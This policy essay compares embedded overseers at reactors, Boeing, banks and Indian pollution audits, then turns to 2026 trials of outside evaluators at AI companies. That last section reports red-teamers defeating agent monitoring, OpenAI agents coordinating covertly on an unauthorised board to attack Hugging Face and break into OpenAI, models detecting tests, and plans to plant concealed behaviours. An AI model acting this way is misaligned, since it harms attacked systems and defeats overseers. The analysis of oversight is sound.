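Direct reporting would be among the easiest practices to copy. An overseer at an AI company could write to the head of the agency every two weeks, and no manager could edit the letter. Regular letters might have brought the clogged filters at Davis-Besse to the attention of senior NRC managers, but somebody would still have had to recognise what the clogging meant.

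Technical depth would be harder for the government to maintain in frontier AI than in naval reactors. Naval Reactors trains engineers for its own reactors and can offer some of them a whole career. It also avoids changing a design without a clear benefit, and developed 27 reactor designs in its first 55 years. Frontier AI developers change their models far more often, so a government expert's knowledge would go out of date sooner. Regular staff exchanges with AI companies could keep that knowledge current, but would increase the risk of regulatory capture.

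Control over speed is the hardest part of the programme to reproduce. The programme pays its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, without bonuses, so they gain little by finishing early or hiding a problem that would cause delay. The Navy loses the use of a submarine while it waits for a repair, but it has no commercial rivals. An AI developer that delays a model may lose sales and investors to a rival that does not. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage among the companies it covers by requiring them all to wait for the same checks, but the regulator would still face companies that wanted the checks to end.

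A government could gain more control by taking over a developer or becoming its only customer. It would then have its own reasons to want the model quickly, especially for military use, and to hide its own mistakes. Naval Reactors has sustained dissent among its engineers within such a system for decades. But its outside reviewers have mostly had to rely on the programme's cooperation, so a government AI project that copied it would need an independent body with a legal right to inspect the work and report to Congress.

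## What audits and staff surveys show about pressure on overseers

Outsiders who wanted to study Naval Reactors mostly had to rely on its cooperation. The NRC and the FAA are easier to study, because inspectors general can question their staff and usually publish the results. Congress has also obtained some of Boeing's survey data. But these sources seldom show whether a particular decision was right.

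### The same rules in four regions

In 2013 GAO examined how consistently the NRC's four regional offices recorded problems. Its auditors visited five plants, interviewed officials and industry representatives, and analysed the agency's data on findings and inspection hours. They found the widest differences in the lowest-risk violations, which made up 98 percent of the total. CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results* gives the figures for 2000 to 2012:

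| Region | Reactors | Low-level violations | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 |
| Midwest | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 |
| Northeast | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 |
| Southeast | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 |

Inspectors in the West recorded 3,225 violations, but would have recorded about 1,200 at the Southeast's rate. NRC officials suggested that inspection time might explain the gap, but GAO found that the region with the fewest inspection hours had the most low-level findings. Shared ownership may explain part of the gap, since more plants in the Southeast belonged to companies with several sites and could draw on those companies' resources. Serious findings varied less between regions, which the NRC attributed to the closer review they receive.

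Counts like these cannot distinguish strict inspectors from badly run plants. The NRC came closer in 2014, when it asked staff from headquarters and all four regions to identify and grade problems in a tabletop exercise. Its analysis that December confirmed that the regions applied some guidance differently, but did not establish whether the West was too strict or the Southeast too lenient.

Limits on how long a resident stays at one plant do little to reduce this kind of inconsistency, because a resident who moves to another plant in the same region still works under the same regional managers. A regulator with a team at each AI developer could check for the problem by giving every team the same evidence to grade.

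### Residents who wait for an answer

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014) asked 144 residents whether they got the help they needed, and 79 replied. Only 51 percent agreed that they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and only 53 percent agreed that headquarters and the regions coordinated well. One resident wrote that anything involving both "takes forever and often involves miscommunication".

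The auditors still concluded that residents generally had enough support to do their jobs. But a plant has its own engineers to argue its side, and residents who cannot get a prompt answer from headquarters may drop concerns they are unsure about. At the time, the NRC had no formal way to collect residents' complaints about support. By February 2016 it had introduced anonymous feedback, according to GAO.

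In its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024), the inspector general's office judged that the NRC was good at keeping staff but slow to hire them. Attrition was 7.4 percent in fiscal year 2023, within the normal federal range of 7 to 9 percent. Hiring took 148 days on average, compared with 101 days across the rest of the government.

Those figures cover the whole agency, so they may not show a shortage of residents. In September 2025 the NRC's commissioners extended the limit on residents' tours because of "continued difficulty" in filling the posts. Commissioner Hanson, who voted for the change before his dismissal, wrote that forcing residents to move every seven years made the posts harder to fill. The staff assured the commissioners that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity during longer tours.

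### Whether NRC staff feel free to disagree

NRC employees can object formally in two ways. They can refuse to concur with a document and record their reasons, or they can file a "differing professional opinion" that challenges an agency position. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) asked all permanent staff about the second of these, and 2,561 of 3,670 people completed the survey:

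| Statement | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| I would be willing to use the programme in appropriate circumstances | 62% |
| Senior management supports it | 49% |
| From what I know or have heard, it is effective | 47% |
| It functions properly | 37% |
| It has no negative effect on careers at the NRC | 31% |

The other 69 percent includes people who had no opinion, so not all of them thought dissent would damage their careers. The NRC scored significantly above the US average in nine of 12 comparable categories. But its lowest score was for how it handled formal dissent, and staff also lacked confidence in senior management. Both weaknesses matter when an inspector and a manager disagree about safety.

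In January 2018 the NRC circulated an internal study of reprisals by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent programmes for years. Lochbaum (2018) discussed it for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. According to Utility Dive's description of a leaked copy, employees who had used the programmes said the agency had passed them over for promotion as a result. Their accounts were firsthand, whereas many of those who answered the 2015 survey were probably relying on what they had heard. Even so, people who lose an argument may blame it for a later disappointment.

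Morale had fallen sharply by the time the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) repeated the survey. Of 2,802 employees, 2,132 replied, and scores dropped in all 12 comparable categories, the largest decline between consecutive surveys since the series began in 1998. Residents had answered much like everyone else in 2015, but by 2020 their views of management and of organisational change were more than 10 points less favourable than the agency average.

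Senior managers were far more positive than the people below them, so a regulator that consulted only its managers would have missed the decline. Employees still felt comfortable disagreeing with colleagues, but they had lost confidence that managers would properly resolve the safety issues staff reported.

A more recent complaint to the inspector general illustrates how hard such cases are to judge from outside. It alleged that an NRC supervisor had suppressed violations that inspectors found at nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General did not substantiate the allegation, and found occasions when the supervisor had come to agree with an inspector. The NRC had recorded one of the disputed violations only as an "observation", and the company still had not resolved it when the investigation ended, though the investigators saw no safety concern.

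Formal dissent also takes time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), which came out of a workshop, recommended matching the effort spent on an objection to its importance for safety. That would suit minor disputes, but someone has to judge an objection's importance before it gets a full hearing, and that judgment can be wrong. At Davis-Besse, managers were told about clogged filters but did not consider them important enough to remember.

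### Boeing's unit members

NRC staff worried about their own managers, while Boeing's unit members worried about managers at the company whose aircraft they were certifying. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA on its commercial aircraft, and more than 500 replied. DeFazio and Larsen, two Democrats who led the House investigation of the 737 MAX, reported that 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

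Yet more than 80 percent were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with such pressure, according to The Wall Street Journal. The two results are compatible because an engineer can know where to complain and still fear the consequences. In its presentation of the results, Boeing warned that "conflict can occur" when employees develop a technical proposal and then have to approve it.

The survey covered several airliners, so it does not measure pressure on the MAX programme in particular. Congress learned of it by luck. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019) reported that an individual gave the results to House investigators and that Boeing had not included them in the documents it formally handed over. An agreement with an AI developer could require it to share any such survey with its outside overseer.

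In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on unit members, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2021 the FAA surveyed 32 of Boeing's unit members, and about a third reported problems such as pressure or difficulty being open with the agency. With so few respondents, three different answers would have changed that share by about nine percentage points. Boeing told Stars and Stripes (2021) that it was treating the matter with "the utmost seriousness" and working to protect the members' independence.

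Boeing later commissioned a larger survey from Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School. Of the just over 1,000 engineers surveyed in the unit, 71 percent replied. Among those who replied, 24 percent (roughly 170 people) feared retaliation for speaking out. Soltes said that about 20 percent would say the same at a typical large multinational, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*.

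The comparison suggests that much of the fear at Boeing is normal for a big company. But most corporate employees do not make safety findings for the government, so a normal level of fear may still be too high for this job. The head of Boeing's unit saw "some progress" in the new data. The fall from 29 to 24 percent is weak evidence of progress, because the earlier question was specifically about reporting undue pressure.

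The expert panel that Congress ordered in 2020 reported in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewing over 250 people at six sites. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against unit members through pay and layoff rankings. The legal ban on interfering with unit members probably would not cover a poor ranking.

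Boeing responded that it had taken important steps to improve its safety culture and had more to do. In April, the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), said its members still doubted that Boeing's internal reporting system was anonymous, and some did not know where to report a concern. The union wanted a programme run jointly by the union, Boeing and the FAA. It was bargaining with Boeing over this proposal and had an interest in finding fault, but the panel had heard similar doubts from the people it interviewed.

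In 2020 a survey found that some of the FAA's own safety staff, who are government employees, also felt pressure from industry. The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, called it "completely unacceptable" that some employees doubted whether anyone took their safety concerns seriously, according to *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*. He promised a new programme for reporting such concerns.

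### Bank examiners who held back

The evidence on bank examiners comes more from interviews and recordings than from surveys. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what its supervisors had missed. The Federal Reserve referred back to his review, *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

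Supervisors told Beim's team that colleagues deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and rewarding them for it. The interviews cannot show how common the problem was, and people looking back on a crisis may exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming. But the New York Fed commissioned the report itself and had little to gain from unflattering findings.

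Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and later alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften that conclusion. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from about 46 hours of meetings that she had secretly recorded.

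In one recording, examiners discussed a meeting with Goldman about a deal that a senior colleague had called "legal but shady". One of them worried that pressing the bank too hard might discourage it from disclosing such deals in future. An examiner who depends on a company for information has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they don't hope to work there. Embedded evaluators at an AI developer would have the same reason, especially if the developer could decline to renew their contract.

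The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra solely for poor performance. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. Experienced examiners may have had good reasons to disagree with a new colleague, and journalists chose which excerpts to publish. The recordings are good evidence of how one team talked after a difficult meeting, but weak evidence about examiners elsewhere. In 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that employees' willingness to share their views on large banks varied between Reserve Banks, and between teams within the same Reserve Bank.

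### Comparing the answers

Unit members felt pressure from the company that paid them and needed their signatures. NRC staff and bank examiners mostly said their own superiors were the obstacle. Regional habits also influenced what NRC inspectors recorded. Paying overseers from public funds or through fees removes one source of pressure but leaves them dependent on the regulator's managers.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the industries, because nobody asked the same question in all of them. Boeing asked about pressure, the NRC asked about a dissent programme, and Beim held interviews. Even identical questions would miss some of the problem, because an examiner who has come to share the outlook of a bank's managers may feel no pressure from them. A survey that finds little pressure could therefore reflect either independence or cultural capture.

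A person can also feel pressure and resist it. According to the FAA, a Boeing unit member had already found a 737 MAX non-compliant when a colleague pressed the member to approve it. Auditors could test whether pressure changes decisions by comparing the decisions of people who reported pressure with those of people who did not, but anonymous surveys make this nearly impossible. They could instead ask independent experts to re-examine a random sample of past decisions without telling them what the original overseer concluded.

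## Statistical studies and experiments on whether inspection works

To find out whether inspection prevents accidents, researchers have to compare places that had more inspection with similar places that had less, using a measure of safety that the inspectors do not produce themselves. Surveys of what inspectors think of their managers do not provide this comparison, and it is rarely possible in nuclear power. Better evidence comes from American savings banks that suddenly lost most of their supervisors in 1983 and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

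### Why nuclear safety is hard to measure

If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, core damage would happen at one of them about once in 500 years. If weaker inspection doubled the risk, it would happen about once in 250 years, and nobody could detect the change by counting accidents.

Researchers therefore count less serious events. The number of unplanned shutdowns depends little on the inspector, but most shutdowns pose little danger. The number of reported events depends on what companies notice and disclose. According to GAO, the NRC found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, but violations are counted only if an inspector notices them.

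A plant with 20 violations whose inspector notices 30 percent of them would have six on record, while a plant with 10 violations whose inspector notices 80 percent would have eight, so the safer plant would look worse. This is why the gap in low-level findings between the NRC's regions was so hard to interpret.

The same problem can hide the benefit of inspection. If a second inspector at the first plant doubled the share of violations noticed to 60 percent, and the company responded by halving the number it committed from 20 to 10, the record would still show six violations. A researcher who had only the record would conclude that the extra inspector had achieved nothing.

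Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, addressed this problem with data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. The basic model treats violations as random events that occur at an average rate of λ per inspection period. If an inspector notices each violation with probability p, the recorded number averages λ × p. Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, since a fault that an inspector finds in June may already have been there in March.

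Nobody can separate λ from p using data from one plant with one inspector. But if two inspectors cover the same plants and one regularly records twice as many violations, the difference probably comes from detection. A model can use many such overlaps to estimate how much inspectors differ and adjust each plant's record for the inspector it had. Feinstein used the results to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules and to study how detection rates varied.

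The method is better at comparing inspectors than at estimating what all of them miss. None of the inspectors at Davis-Besse recognised what the rust meant, so a model built on their reports would not have revealed the problem either. Feinstein's data also come from the 1980s or earlier, long before the NRC adopted its current system for grading findings.

### Studies of owners and licences

From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. For example, if yearly shutdowns fell by three at the sold reactors and by two at the others, the estimated effect of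 the sales would be one fewer shutdown a year.

Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved after the sales. The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated more electricity. In a London School of Economics blog article, Hausman (2014) suggested that owners who sell at market prices have a reason to maintain their plants well, because they lose a lot of money when a plant shuts down, and that this explained both results.

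The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The data cover decades of reactor operation, so a result that depends on those two years is unreliable.

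The NRC inspected both groups of plants, so the comparison cannot measure what its inspectors contributed. Hausman still thought the regulator was essential to the result. The law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe, so the profit motive alone is too weak to prevent one, and owners care more about the cost of an outage if the regulator can order a shutdown. Hausman also warned that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. The study could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so Hausman had to assume that it rises and falls with the smaller events.

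*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a preprint on government scrutiny in reactor licensing, reports that reactors with longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many statistical adjustments. The reviews may have uncovered faults. But review length was not random, and reviews also tended to take longer where state governments took a more active part. An owner who faced determined local critics might have run the plant more carefully whatever the reviewers found.

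None of these studies isolates the effect of resident inspectors. Every operating site has had at least one since 1981, so there are no plants without them to compare against. The NRC filled most of the posts just after Three Mile Island, when it was also changing much else about how it regulated plants. Vacancies are not random either. The NRC left Davis-Besse short-staffed partly because it thought well of the plant.

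The NRC could have learned more from its 2026 cuts by starting them at half the sites, chosen at random. The longer limit on residents' tours may still offer a small test. A resident whose seven years ended in June 2026 normally had to leave, while one whose seven years would have ended that July could stay. Researchers could compare what inspectors later found at the two groups of plants, though with about 20 such moves a year, collecting enough data would take a long time.

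### INPO and the problem of two overseers

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American reactors, as the NRC does. The utilities set it up after Three Mile Island, and it monitors its members' operating data, visits their plants and shares lessons among them. The utilities expected the public to blame the whole industry for an accident at any one company, so each had an interest in how the others behaved. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

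*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh described INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Former NRC official Scott Morris said the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO.

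The best-known attempt to estimate INPO's effect is Khan's (1998) MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry and connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. In the results Camacho describes, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

A simulation like this can show how sharing lessons might improve a plant, but the size of the improvement depends on the modeller's assumptions, such as how quickly a utility learns from a warning. Khan did not compare real plants with and without INPO's help, and by 1998 every plant had it.

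INPO and the tougher NRC that emerged after Three Mile Island began work at about the same time and covered the same plants, so any improvement since then could come from either of them or from the utilities. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong NRC, INPO and the NRC's greater focus on risk, without trying to separate their effects.

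A researcher with access to INPO's records could compare shutdowns before and after INPO's visits, and do the same for the NRC's team inspections. If shutdowns became less frequent after INPO's visits but not after the NRC's inspections, INPO would deserve more of the credit. This would work only if neither organisation timed its visits in response to problems at a plant, and it would miss any benefit from plants preparing all year for both.

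New companies may provide another comparison, since only one of the nine in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. But their reactors will differ from existing ones in size, design and staffing, so a difference in safety could have many causes.

The question has become more urgent because Nieh has defended the NRC's plans to inspect less by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO produced most of the improvement, the NRC can probably withdraw some inspectors safely. But if utilities follow INPO's advice partly because the NRC could otherwise penalise them, INPO will become less effective as the NRC withdraws. The existing studies cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

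### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

Supervisors spend more time on larger and riskier banks, so a fair test needs a case in which supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks.

One such case began at the Federal Home Loan Bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, which supervised savings and loan associations in five states from New Mexico to Mississippi. These associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the bank moved to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. The move was rushed and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided nearly 500 thrifts between them.

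In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same federal rules. Their main estimates used financial reports from the end of 1981 to mid-1985, and they tracked failures up to 1990. Thrifts had recently gained permission to lend more for offices, shops and property development. This lending was riskier than lending to homeowners, and few thrift managers knew much about it.

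| Measure | Estimated effect of losing the supervisors |
|---|---|
| Risky property lending and investment, as a share of assets | Up by 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and by more than 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Growth in total assets | 15 to 21 percent faster |
| Capital ratio that thrifts reported | Up by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Capital ratio without accounting devices | Down by about 1 percentage point |
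| Odds of failure | Up by 30 percent |

The two capital ratios are the most useful result for anyone designing oversight. Capital absorbs a bank's losses. The unsupervised thrifts' reported capital ratio rose slightly, but their actual ratio fell. They hid the decline by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital. An overseer who relied on the thrifts' own reports would have thought they were becoming safer when they were becoming more likely to fail.

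Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This rough calculation assumes that risky lending was as dangerous in this district as elsewhere. Failures there also cost more relative to the thrift's size, partly because supervisors were slower to close insolvent thrifts.

The study is persuasive because two comparisons count against the obvious alternative explanation, which is that oil prices were falling and Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to a different district. Commercial banks in the five states had the same local economy as the thrifts but different supervisors, and they showed no similar change. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision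 and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), has the same main conclusions.

The study's main weakness is that it covers one event in one region, at a time when thrifts had unusual new freedom to take risks. The region also lost almost all of its supervisors. The study is strong evidence against leaving companies nearly unsupervised, but the NRC cannot use it to estimate how much a 38 percent cut in inspection hours would reduce safety.

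The recovery began in early 1986, when other districts lent about 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week review. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. The visitors' findings led to a surge of enforcement actions and more than 500 criminal referrals, and the growth in risky lending stopped. The visitors had no history with the thrifts, which counts against the idea that an overseer must spend years inside a company to be useful. But there were many of them, and few regulators could sustain such an effort for long.

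### Comparing more attention with less

In normal times every bank gets some supervision, but the amount varies. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the fact that the Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts and examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each. A mid-sized bank that is among the largest in its district may therefore get closer attention than a similar bank in a district with larger banks.

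The Federal Reserve's confidential records of examiners' hours confirmed the difference. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary of an earlier version of the paper, the more closely supervised banks had fewer overdue loans but set aside similar reserves against losses. This suggests that extra attention makes banks more cautious even when all of them already have examiners, which is closer to the choice most regulators face. But a district's largest banks may differ from similar banks elsewhere in other ways, such as having more local borrowers to choose from, which could also explain the result.

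Examiners also differ in how strict they are. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, so researchers can compare the same bank under both. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used these turns and found that banks put off correcting problems until the stricter examiners arrived, according to Kandrac and Schlusche. A bank's condition during one agency's turn therefore partly reflects what the bank expects from the next, so it is hard to attribute the result to either agency.

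Agarwal and co-authors found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient they were, whereas the thrift study found that staffing mattered a great deal. These results are compatible because hiring more people does not necessarily make a lenient agency strict, but two supervisors cannot restrain hundreds of companies, even if they are strict.

### The Gujarat experiment

The bank studies rely on accidents of history and geography, but in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, researchers could randomly choose which plants got a different kind of auditor.

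Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private firm to audit them each year. The auditors visited three times, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants chose and paid their auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements, and some auditors evidently did not take them.

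Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around two cities. They randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
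- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors received 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, which gave the researchers an independent measurement for both groups.

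| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Readings just below the limit were still far more common in the auditors' reports than in the independent measurements.

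Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing who chose and paid the auditors, and what happened when their figures were wrong, rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The three-year limit had not prevented false reports under the old system, because a plant could choose another lenient firm after three years.

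Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount compared with how widely plants differed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This happened because the regulator was far more likely to threaten plants over extreme violations, so accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly when its owner had reason to fear them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

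The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 a plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not assign it separately from the other changes. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who rechecked their work.

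### What carries over to embedded oversight

The studies support having enough capable inspectors who do not depend on the company. They are not evidence for stationing inspectors inside it permanently, because the thrift supervisors, the visitors of 1986 and the Gujarat auditors all travelled to the companies they checked. The main argument for permanent placement is still that residents and other insiders can see things that visitors cannot.

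Rechecking would be easy to adopt, and in one respect easier for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions can change between an audit and a recheck ten days later, so even an honest auditor may look wrong. A saved copy of an AI model does not change, so a second team could repeat the first team's tests under the same conditions. But the second team could not repeat an interview with a worried employee or a meeting about whether to release the model, so rechecks would cover only part of an embedded evaluator's work.

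Two independent teams could also help with the detection problem. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in a model and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Its 10 would then imply a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. But if the teams share training and assumptions, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and more will remain than this estimate suggests.

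A regulator could test for shared blind spots by planting a flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Nobody would damage a reactor to test its inspectors, but a regulator could have a copy of a model trained to conceal a dangerous behaviour and give it to evaluators without telling them about the flaw. The share of planted flaws they found would be a direct estimate of p, which Feinstein had to infer from inspection records.

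Accurate findings would still need consequences to change behavior. Gujarat's moderately polluting plants faced few consequences from an honest report, and they did not cut their pollution. Similarly, an evaluator free of financial pressure may describe a developer's problems more truthfully without getting the developer to fix them. The 2026 trials differed in how they handled evaluators' financial independence.

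A government could randomise oversight within AI companies, because there are too few frontier developers to place overseers in half of them and compare the results. It could draw lots to decide which evaluators go to which developer and which internal projects get a second review. If it kept the results from the start, it could learn within a few years whether the second reviews were finding serious problems that the first reviews missed. The NRC has not run such a test in the nearly half a century it has had resident inspectors.

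## Trials of embedded evaluators at AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators examine their internal systems. No law required this, and the terms changed from one visit to the next. AI companies also still choose their auditors. In Gujarat, audits of plants became more honest once the plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

| When (2026) | Company | Evaluators | Length | Subject |
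|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR employee | Three weeks | Monitoring of the company's AI agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | Two people from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six days | The agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Results published in October | OpenAI | One person from METR, one from Redwood Research | Three weeks | Monitoring of the company's AI agents |
| August to October | Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Eleven weeks | How much AI speeds up the company's research |
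| Announced in October | Anthropic | Six METR employees | Ongoing | Risk assessments |
| Agreements signed in November | OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Four months for Apollo | Models during training and internal use |

### The first visits

AI agents at these companies write code and run experiments with little supervision, so the companies use monitoring systems to flag misbehavior. Charnock and colleagues describe how, in March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said that none of them seriously undermined what Anthropic had published about the risk of sabotage by its model. Outsiders had to take this on trust because Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while the public got only a short post. Even within METR, only some of the staff could read a redacted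 version.

The next visit followed a real failure in July, when OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

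OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and 13, Fortune (2026) reported. Earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat were out of scope, according to the METR text quoted in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the most useful evidence was years old by the time anyone found the hole in the reactor vessel head, and an investigation confined to one week would have missed it.

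The evaluators could not question the model mainly responsible for the incident or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues add that there was too much material for three people to read, so the team passed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Those agents mostly ran on an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident, so the team depended on OpenAI for both its evidence and its tools.

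OpenAI did extend the team's access beyond the two-day visit it had planned, inviting them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. The team produced a 91-page report, and METR stated that the report pointed out any redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions.

In October METR published the results of another exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. They also found new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but that METR had not verified this. The OCC's experience at JPMorgan, where nobody checked whether the bank had complied with the 2010 demand, is a good reason to let evaluators return and check the fixes.

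### The September pledges

These visits were one-off projects. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. He wanted the companies to slow down together, which would require each of them to believe that the others were keeping their promises. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic would start giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever its competitors did.

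Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord's promise is much looser than Amodei's, because a company could work with an auditor without giving anyone an employee's access.

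Anthropic explained its reasons on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but publishing some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it. Evaluators also have reason to want access to more than a finished model, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the limits of checks made just before release.

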